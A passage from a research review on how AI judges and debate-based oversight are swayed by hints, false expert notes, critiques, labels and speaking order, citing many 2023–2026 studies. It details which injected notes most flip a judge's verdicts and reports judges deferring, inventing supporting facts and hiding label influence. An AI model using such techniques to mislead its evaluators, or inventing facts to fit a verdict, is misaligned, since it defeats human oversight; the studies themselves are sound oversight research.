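Nearly all of the nine models answered more accurately when a new fact supported what they already believed than when it contradicted that belief. Bias may not explain all of this gap, because a model that repeated its last answer every time would be right whenever a new fact confirmed that answer and wrong whenever one overturned it.

The separate question about each fact gives better evidence. In a coherence shift, a model that believed Atool was heavy would tend to mislabel the exception as harmless. Several models instead correctly labelled such a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway, so their mistake came after they had assessed the evidence. This doesn't rule out coherence shifts, because the labels record only the direction of an effect, and a model could call a fact weakening while giving it too little weight.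 The models also often got the labels wrong. In the easier puzzles, Gemma-4-12B chose the right label 61.6% of the time and the right conclusion 87.2% of the time.

*Cherry-pick Override* reports a similar gap for judges that check factual claims. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four judges could have answered "conflicting", but picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of them. The study then showed the same judges the evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether it conflicted. Two judges gave answers valid enough to analyse. They reported a conflict on about two thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side, compared with fewer than 12% of the claims where picking a side was correct.

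The judges only had to say whether there was a conflict, so their answers don't show whether they had marked down the losing side. They also picked a side about as often when there was too little evidence for either as when there was a conflict. This suggests that they were generally reluctant to withhold a verdict, which would explain many of the errors without any re-rating.

### When reasoning settles on an answer

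Many AI judges write out their reasoning before they decide. If a judge settles on an answer early, the rest of its reasoning may do little more than justify that answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested for this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They used three models on problems in mathematics, logic and science.

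Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning, and stayed high afterwards. The Gemma model often settled on an answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models then expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but this rarely changed the answer.

Before the jump, models often had considerable confidence in a different answer, then dropped it. Settling early is also reasonable in mathematics, where a model that has solved a problem should keep its answer while checking its work. Scalena and colleagues left out traces in which reasoning had little effect on the model's confidence, which may make the jumps look more typical than they are.

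The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy factual questions, the probes could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions, the models seemed to work out the answer as they reasoned. When a model wrote that it was changing course, the probes usually showed a large shift in belief too. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), when models eventually answered correctly, they could already do so after the first step of their reasoning in fewer than 5% of cases.

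A probe can also find an answer that the model has not yet settled on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) focuses on this distinction. To test whether such an early signal affects the final answer, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question.

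Cox and colleagues used probes to read the models' activity just before the reasoning began. The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, and less well for logic problems, where models had more need to reason. The team then altered the activity to push the models towards the opposite answer, and often succeeded. Some models invented facts to support their new answer, including one that wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

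The invented facts are the closest result in these experiments to a coherence shift, because the researchers imposed the lean and the model's account of the facts changed to fit it. However, they kept altering the model's activity while it wrote, so they may have changed its statements directly rather than through the lean. The same intervention rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model they also tested.

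Contrary arguments could still change a model's early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading versions, all five abandoned correct answers to the anachronism questions more than half the time, even though the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

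## Experiments that give the judge a hint or a critique first

Researchers can also make the judge lean towards one answer by telling it what someone else has concluded. Most of these experiments record only verdicts or overall scores. A few also record the judge's account of the evidence, which helps to distinguish a coherence shift from deference.

### A false note to judges with tools

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that decided whether an AI agent had completed a task. Each judge read the full record of the agent's work and could investigate for itself by running code, querying databases and inspecting files. Automatic tests determined the right answer.

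The judges assessed each task three times, and the majority counted as the verdict. They then repeated this with an extra sentence in their instructions that contradicted their first verdict. A judge that had passed the work was told that a domain expert had confidently found some requirements unmet, while a judge that had failed it was told that the expert had found all the requirements met.

The table shows the harmful flip rate, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong once it read the note.

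| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Organising files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command-line tasks | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Fixing software bugs | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Average | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

The highest figure, 77%, comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent in the last two sets of tasks, so Sonnet's low rates there may reflect a preference for its own work.

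Some flips are probably noise. A judge that is right in 80% of single runs on a task would still return a wrong majority about 10% of the time if it simply tried again. This matters most for a weaker note that Brown and colleagues tested, in which a reviewer admitted to only skimming the work, because that note flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

The notes were true whenever the judge's first verdict was wrong. In the published counts, Opus changed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its right ones, while Sonnet changed 33% and 11%. The other two judges showed the same pattern. The evidence therefore seems to have made judges somewhat less likely to change correct verdicts, although judges may also be less consistent on tasks they get wrong.

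### What makes a note persuasive

To compare different notes, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 records of failed work and a list of seven or nine types of error. Sonnet marked the types it found, both with and without a note claiming that all were present. The table shows how many previously unmarked types the note led Sonnet to add.

| Feature of the note | Version | Share of unmarked types added |
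|---|---|---|
| Framing | States that the errors are present | 46–65% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert | 79.8% |
| | Reviewer | 68.5% |
| | No source | 61.9% |
| | Automated checker | 53.5% |
| | Another AI judge | 38.1% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62.4% |
| | "Likely" | 40.9% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35.3% |
| | "Possibly" | 21.9% |
| Placement | In the judge's instructions | 77.2% |
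| | In a user message after the record | 65.6% |
| | As one of the agent's own messages | 43.2% |

A confident claim had more effect when it had no source than when it came from an automated checker. Repeating it 25 times throughout the agent's record had no more effect than including it once.

The note named every type of error, so Sonnet could have copied them one by one. These results therefore don't show a lean spreading from one judgement to another. A better test would use a note that names only one type of error. If Sonnet then marked unrelated types as well, that would be much stronger evidence of a coherence shift.

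In four of the five sets of tasks, notes that falsely claimed failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that falsely claimed success. On web research, the rates were 53% and 14%. Bug fixing was the exception, at 21% and 36%. Perhaps most work contains some borderline flaw that a judge can use to justify failing it, whereas to pass failed work the judge has to explain away a real defect. The bug fixes often came with passing tests, which may have made them harder for a judge to fail.

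### Deference and re-reading

Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, sort the harmful flips into three types by majority vote. The models compared each judge's reasoning with and without the note.

- In over-trust, the judge found the same decisive evidence as before, then adopted the note's verdict anyway.
- In hallucination, it invented a fact or a requirement to support the note.
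- In under-investigation, it stopped looking once it found something that agreed with the note.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. The other two judges had a more even mix.

In one over-trust case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it again confirmed this, but wrote that it was deferring to the expert and failed the work with 70% confidence. The judge still accepted that the evidence pointed to success, so this isn't a coherence shift.

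The judge's shift from 99% confidence in success to 70% confidence in failure is probably too large to be rational deference to an expert. Suppose the expert is equally likely to be wrong in either direction and makes errors independently of the judge. The expert would then have to be right about 99.6% of the time to justify the shift. If the expert were right 90% of the time, the judge should still have been 92% confident that the work had succeeded.

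The over-trust category also includes cases that look much more like coherence shifts. In one, an agent answering a research question about films named a Wikipedia cast page in a footnote without linking to it, and cited a Simple English Wikipedia page for another film. Without the note, the judge decided that the footnote implied the link and accepted the other page. With the note, it counted the missing link as a failure and called the other page a questionable choice. The judge had found the same evidence both times, but it interpreted two separate details less favourably when it had the note. It passed the work in all three runs without the note and failed it in all three runs with the note.

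Brown and colleagues call this evidence re-weighting. They don't report how much of the over-trust in harmful flips was re-weighting, so we can't read the 67–75% figures as the share of pure deference. They did count the two separately when the note corrected a wrong verdict. Re-weighting accounted for 38% of those corrections, deference for 29%, and a useful new check for the remaining 33%. Judges may therefore often re-read the evidence to fit a note, and this sometimes helps.

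Even the film case is inconclusive, because a warning that something is missing might make a judge stricter about every borderline detail without changing how strongly it thinks each detail supports a verdict. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the judge to assess unrelated work in the same session, since general strictness should affect that work too.

Invented support is less closely connected to a coherence shift. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files correctly, then speculated that the real test would look in a different folder. It made the case fit the verdict by adding a new claim rather than re-rating the evidence it already had. Brown and colleagues' classification also overstated how often this happened. When three people classified 97 of the flips, they agreed on hallucination in 9 cases, while the models had chosen it in 26. The people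 attributed 73% of the flips to over-trust and 18% to under-investigation.

### Evidence gathered under a lean

A judge's lean can affect its verdict before it rates anything, by leading it to investigate less. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but instead made its own table of 12. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note claiming success, the judge did not count them. It noticed the sample data but called it a minor concern and gave a score of 95. Giving the sample data so little weight resembles a coherence shift, but the judge also had less evidence that the problem was serious.

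More investigation didn't always protect the judges. For the two Claude models, harmful flips were more common in runs with more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, they were less common in longer runs (−0.27 and −0.12). These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not assign the number of turns, so harder tasks may have taken more turns and also made the judges easier to flip. The models may also fail in different ways, since extra checking can help a judge that investigates too little but not one that finds the right evidence and then defers.

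A judge that never sees a hint can still receive evidence shaped by it. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, studied AI agents that monitored Bitcoin transactions for crime. An investigator agent saw a risk score and then gathered evidence, which a judge used to decide whether to flag the transaction. When the researchers hid the score from the judge, they could still predict from the evidence whether it had been high or low. Given one high-score and one low-score transaction, the prediction would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. Useful clues included how many wallets the investigator had looked up and whether it had reached its step limit.

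The same study tested whether judges would follow a visible score over facts they could read. In matched cases of lawful and unlawful activity, Llama 3.1 8B followed a misleading score in 96% of trials, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 16%. However, the judges were instructed to match their verdicts to a risk level based on the score. When the instructions described the score as uncertain, raising it from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the 8B model's flag rate by 48 percentage points and the other three models' rates by only 5 to 10 points.

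### Earlier scores and labels

A hint can influence a judge even if it contains no argument or verdict on the current work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a supposed score for an earlier attempt. That score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

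Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. In a few cases examined more closely, the presence of an earlier score in the prompt mattered much more than its value. This looks more like a general expectation of poor work than a pull towards a particular number. That expectation could have made each flaw seem worse, or the judge might have subtracted something from its final score.

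Judges may also choose which source to trust instead of weighing each item. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges who received a record with gaps missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When a warning lowered their trust in the record, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of those problems again, and their false alarms returned to about the level seen without the record. The paper suggests that they switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

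A hint can also shift a judge's verdict without the judge mentioning it. *The Silent Judge* had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one text from each of 200 pairs, made up of 100 pairs of answers from a question-and-answer forum and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers attached false labels saying who wrote each text or when it was written, then swapped the labels. The table shows how often the judge chose the first text in each pair.

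| Judge and texts | First text has the favoured label | Labels swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, forum answers: 2025 against 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini, forum answers: 2025 against 1950 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, stories: 2025 against 1950 | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini, stories: 2025 against 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o, forum answers: expert against unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
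| Gemini, stories: human against AI | 83% | 61% | 22 points |

The judges never gave the label as a reason in their explanations, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. The label may have made a text seem clearer to the judge, which would be close to a coherence shift. But the required format put the choice before the explanation, so the judge may have picked a text because of its label and then listed whatever merits it could find. Having the judge score clarity and completeness separately before choosing would help to distinguish these possibilities.

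A date can be a reasonable clue for a question about science or technology, but it's harder to see why it should matter for a short story. The smallest differences also may not mean much, because with 100 pairs a 4-point gap is a net change of only four choices.

### People who already know the AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking an AI they knew was usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, talked to the old model GPT-3.5, and then gave new probabilities. The model's own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right for three of each person's four questions.

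After the conversation, people's estimated probability that the model's answer was right rose from 53% to 81%. They were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone (75%). The odds they gave the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, but only about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. These results came from an exploratory analysis, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Reading the arguments may have kept participants from favouring one option early, or only made them less willing to accept the model's answer.

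The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate.

The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

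Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A Bayesian who correctly judged the strength of each source would on average lose confidence, measured in log-odds, in a wrong answer. The participants must therefore have misjudged some of what they found.

GPT-4's answer may not have caused the mistake, because questions that misled GPT-4 may also have led people to misleading websites. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, so many of the questions were difficult even without a hint. A better comparison would track how much confidence people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answers gained in the same wrong options. A test for a coherence shift would also need ratings of the individual sources from people who had and hadn't seen the answer.

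### Critiques of finished work

Unlike a bare hint, a critique can point to something the judge can check. Saunders and colleagues experimented with critiques of summaries, and later work found that critiques also helped people find flaws in computer code, but that critics could invent problems.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critiques with five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic who could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. A single critique was almost as useful as a full debate.

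In three of the pairs, the critic improved the judge's verdicts. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower in full debates than when it heard only the proposer, and it rejected correct solutions about as often. Reading the solution first evidently didn't stop these judges from accepting a good objection.

The other two pairs showed no significant improvement. Their critics were no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions, and the judges checked less for themselves when given a critique. Among correct verdicts, the share in which gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself fell from 67% with the solution alone to 16% when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61% to 25%. In the three successful pairs, this share was at least 97% with a critique. The weaker judges treated the critique as testimony to summarise, which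 resembles the deference Brown and colleagues found.

These critics chose which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show how judges respond to deliberately false criticism. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested misleading text in favour of an answer. Its 14 judges, which could process images, assessed answers with and without a plausible explanation. The explanation lowered their rejection rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by about 11 points for correct ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

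The judges had become more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. A lower standard for acceptance would produce this pattern, but so could a coherence shift, if an explanation made every objection seem a little weaker.

### Committing before the critique

A judge could record its own verdict before reading a critique, so that the critique can't shape its first impression. But it may then defend that verdict. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was much less likely to follow contrary advice when it could see its first answer, though the advice was another model's answer without any argument.

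Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user gave it as a reply to their answer than when the two were presented together for evaluation. Detailed reasoning made the models more likely to change their answer, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback swayed them more than a formal critique did, even when the casual feedback gave no reasons.

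Committing to an answer therefore doesn't always make a model stubborn. But the two formats also differed in who seemed to be speaking, and a model may give way to a user because its training rewarded agreeableness. Neither experiment shows whether judges of other models' work should commit first. A judge that sticks to its verdict will reject true critiques as well as false ones, so a fair test would need both kinds, and a group of judges that read the critique without recording a verdict first.

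*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines a different kind of commitment, in which the judge writes the critique itself. It found that judges who gave a verdict before their critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, their critiques also matched their verdicts better than those of judges who wrote the critique first. A judge that has already decided can make its critique match perfectly by mentioning only the points that support its verdict, so the better match doesn't mean that these critiques described the evidence more faithfully.

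## Debate experiments

A judge's early lean toward one side should do the most damage in a debate, because the right answer may depend on a reply the judge hasn't read yet. But most researchers who run debates want to know whether judges reach the truth, so they record verdicts and sometimes confidence, but almost never what the judge thought of each argument.

### Two debaters or one adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced in competitive debating. In each debate, two people who had read a science fiction story defended different answers to a difficult question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. In a second arrangement, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended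 the wrong answer half the time.

| Who argued | Judge right after a debate | Judge right after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate had an only just significant advantage when the debaters were people (p = 0.04) and none when they were GPT-4. GPT-4 debated poorly, and about a third of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, with judges right 87% of the time in those cases and 74% when it defended the right answer.

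Consultancy is the extreme case of a one-sided opening because the judge never hears a reply. Human advisers who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges did better with an opponent present, so they can't have been dismissing every reply.

The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. In later rounds, one wrote first and the other could respond, but the judge saw neither speech until both had finished. Michael and colleagues chose at random who wrote first, so any advantage from going first or second would not favour the truth on average.

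The effect of extra rounds is harder to judge, because the judges chose when to stop and a long debate may have been a difficult one. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and consultancies with people lasted 4.0. The mistakes are more informative. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing sides.

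Early stopping lets a lean decide the verdict even if the judge rates every argument fairly, because the judge never reads the reply. The scoring rule made this more likely for overconfident judges. A judge's score was:

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who feels 99.5% sure expects to gain at most 0.045 points from becoming certain, which is less than the penalty for another round. Judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate between people were right only 88% of the time, so some of them probably had more to gain from continuing than they thought.

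These judges also gave a probability before the debate and after every round, in effect a series of interim verdicts. Researchers could use these probabilities to trace how a judge comes to favour one side, but the debaters saw them too and could adapt their next speech to the judge's current view. Michael and colleagues say they did not test whether debate withstands confirmation bias, and their judges nearly always began close to 50%.

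In 2024, two teams used language models instead of people as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues) used both people and weaker models as judges. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) used only models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy in both studies.

Carro and colleagues reported in 2026 that people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not. This result could mean that the models settled on an answer early or that they couldn't follow the arguments.

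### Rhetoric in detective stories

Liu and colleagues studied how far rhetoric can move human judges who see the same evidence. They had language models argue over whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. The two sides alternated through six speeches: two openings that set out facts, two accusations and two rebuttals.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 debates in all. In an altered debate, one side used one of four techniques in its accusation and rebuttal:

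- anchoring, in which it kept returning to a fact from its opening and asked whether anything outweighed it
- verbosity, in which it added another reason and more supporting facts
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two explanations
- jargon, in which it described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language

The other side's speeches stayed the same. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

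Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant on its own. People who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

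The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of a typical attempt at such rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues used only rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model. Before recruiting anyone, they showed each altered debate to six model judges. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version.

Compared with the plain debates, the techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. The first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts in the plain debates, 66.9% when the first speaker used a technique and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point average is half the gap between the last two figures, so it does not show this difference between the speakers. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the difference may be chance, but one would not expect it if people had stopped listening after the first side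 spoke.

The anchoring technique is less relevant to a judge's early lean than its name suggests. Every version of a story had the same openings and only the later speeches changed, so the experiment measured the effect of a debater who keeps stressing an opening fact, not whether the judge's first impression lasted.

### The first speaker's advantage

In the same study, people were right more often when the true side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. This looks like a strong primacy effect, especially since the second speaker also had the last word.

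Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. The table shows how accurate the people who explained their verdicts were across plain and altered debates, and what the six model judges chose in the plain debates.

| Story | Who spoke first | People who were right | Models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True side | 72% | 3 of 6 |
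| *The Diamond Necklace* | True side | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False side | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False side | 29% | 3 of 6 |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the two stories in which the false side opened, which is as large as the supposed effect of order. If order made no difference, the two stories in which the true side opened would still be the two easiest one time in six by chance. The published significance test gives p < 0.001, but it treats the participants as independent and does not account for there being only four stories. Swapping the order of the speakers in each story would solve this problem, but adding thousands of participants would not.

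The model results are a weak check on whether some stories simply gave the true side a better case. If so, the stories that people found easy should also have been easy for models. Instead, models chose correctly in 5 of 12 cases when the true side opened and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. They chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 cases, while most people chose the first. People and models may have opposite order effects, or they may find different clues convincing. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 31% of the time, so the model results are inconclusive.

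The participants' explanations come closer to showing how they weighed the evidence. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the case against the culprit depends on the marks her heels left in a carpet, while the case against the innocent colonel includes his large pockets. People who cited physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, compared with 4 out of 16 for the others. Liu and colleagues cautiously suggest directing judges towards physical evidence.

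But the heel marks are the evidence for the right answer, so people who had chosen that answer for any reason would tend to mention them. Each person wrote one explanation, after the verdict. Some may have noticed the carpet and concluded that the woman in heels was guilty. Others may have already suspected her and then found the carpet more telling, and only they would show a coherence shift.

### Agents that answer one another

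In another kind of debate, several models discuss a question, revise their answers and then vote, with no outside judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one speak in turn for four rounds, with the strong model either first or last. They tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions.

Influence was measured on questions that the strong and weak models had answered differently when alone, and for which the group later adopted one of those two answers. The group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

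Xu and colleagues call this first-speaker bias. It differs from a judge's order effect because the speaking order changes what the agents write, whereas an outside judge who reads a finished transcript can't influence the speeches. A weak model that speaks after the strong one can adopt its answer and repeat its reasoning, and the third model then reads this as a second opinion.

A strong model that speaks last also faces two earlier speakers, who may already agree with each other, so some of its lost influence could come from majority pressure rather than speaking order. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could put the strong model between the weak ones or show it a single opponent.

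Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write their views independently, then changed only the order in which other agents read them. Views placed later had more influence. The evidence from discussions between models thus points to recency when the text is fixed and to primacy when each speaker can respond to the previous one. The evidence in front of a debate judge is more like the fixed text.

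A further test suggests that accommodation explains part of the first speaker's advantage. When Xu and colleagues instructed the strong model to be less agreeable, it regained 9.6 of the 21 points of influence it had lost by speaking last, and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Instructing it to be more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points and the group's accuracy by 5.1. Accommodation is the simpler explanation, but the test doesn't exclude the possibility that the model came to see its own argument as weaker, because such a model might also respond to an instruction to be less agreeable.

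The first speaker's influence can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran political debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. A separate model scored the attitude in each statement. All three agents began further to the right when the Republican opened and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, after ten rounds, attitudes were much the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

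The two results are compatible. A multiple-choice answer can win a majority in the first round and keep it, whereas agents with assigned political identities have a position to return to. Neither study asked the agents what they thought of particular arguments.

### Debaters who become surer of winning

Ideally, an experimenter testing for a coherence shift would assign the lean at random. Debates come close to this because the organiser decides which side each debater takes. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 public policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, each debater privately estimated its probability of winning.

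The debaters' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% after the opening speech, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. One side wins each debate, so the average should have been 50% throughout. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning.

These debaters started out overconfident and moved further from the right average, so initial underconfidence, which could explain a positive Martingale Score, can't explain this result. Confidence also rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated copies of themselves, so differences in skill can't explain it either. Even when the prompt told these models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

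At each point, a debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. This unanswered speech could explain some overconfidence, but it doesn't explain the rise, because the same imbalance existed after the opening, when the debater had read only its own speech.

A model would produce this pattern if it rated its opponent's points lower because it had a side to defend, or if it had learned to sound more confident towards the end of a speech contest. The prompt also instructed the models to win, which a judge would not be asked to do, and a probability of winning does not measure the quality of any single argument. In Engel and Rahal's experiment, students who acted as attorneys also re-rated considerations in their client's favour, while those who acted as judges shifted much less. Results from advocates may therefore exaggerate how much a neutral judge would shift.

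### How much the advocate matters

Suttle and Lillis measured how much a verdict depends on who writes the arguments, using 15 appeal cases that had divided real judges. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty versions of these and other models, differing in size and in how long they could reason, then decided the cases.

The better advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. Each advocate argued for both sides equally often, so it would have won half of its cases if only the merits mattered. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won between 63% and about 90% of the time against GPT-4o, the weakest, with most judges.

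Part of this advantage may be legitimate, since a good advocate can raise a legal point that the judge would otherwise miss. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. When the same model argued both sides, the advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Better legal content therefore helped a little, and presumably much of the advantage came from how the advocates wrote.

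Repeating the GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 contests with the parties in reverse order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Eight of the 20 judges showed a significant position bias, three towards the party presented first and five towards the second.

Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge gave its most common verdict when it saw no arguments. For a judge that did so 89% of the time, two runs would disagree on between 11% and 20% of cases. The lower figure applies if a few cases are 50/50 and the rest are stable, and the higher one if all cases are equally unstable. The last column below shows the results of this calculation for six of the judges.

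| Judge | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts for the party presented first | Disagreement expected between two identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short reasoning | 11% | 51% | 11–20% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 53% | 11–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 18% | 44% | 3–6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 41% | 6–11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 12–21% |
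| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 28–40% |

By this estimate, order may have had no effect on Gemini or GPT-5.1, but it clearly affected the other four. The comparison is rough because a judge's consistency may change once it has arguments to read. GPT-5-nano favoured neither position overall, yet it changed more than half of its verdicts.

The choice of advocate made less difference to GPT-5-nano than to almost any other judge, apparently because it couldn't tell which of two opposed arguments was better. A single unopposed argument usually persuaded it. In a second test, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite verdict. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time.

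If a debate judge's verdicts barely change with the quality of a reply, the judge may have re-rated the reply to fit the side it already favoured, or it may be unable to assess replies at all.

In another version of the same test, the judge could see its original decision before it read the contrary argument. The effect depended on the model family. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning changed its verdict in 19% of cases without this reminder and 6% with it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model went from 74% to 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with long reasoning changed its verdict more often with the reminder, going from 11% to 55%, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, from 29% to 88%.

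Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude results to a trained habit of agreeing with users, because with the reminder, the argument arrived as a user's reply to the judge. Kim and Khashabi found a similar susceptibility to counterarguments that arrive as replies. The judge did not rate the argument itself in either version, so a Claude model that changed its verdict might have found the argument stronger, or might have given way without thinking it any better.

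### Ratings of single arguments

Unlike the other experiments, *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* required its models to assess every argument. Four models, including the older GPT-4o, ranked the arguments in 19 online debates by strength. The study then divided each debate into quarters and compared the rankings with those of the formal method, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

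| Instructions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

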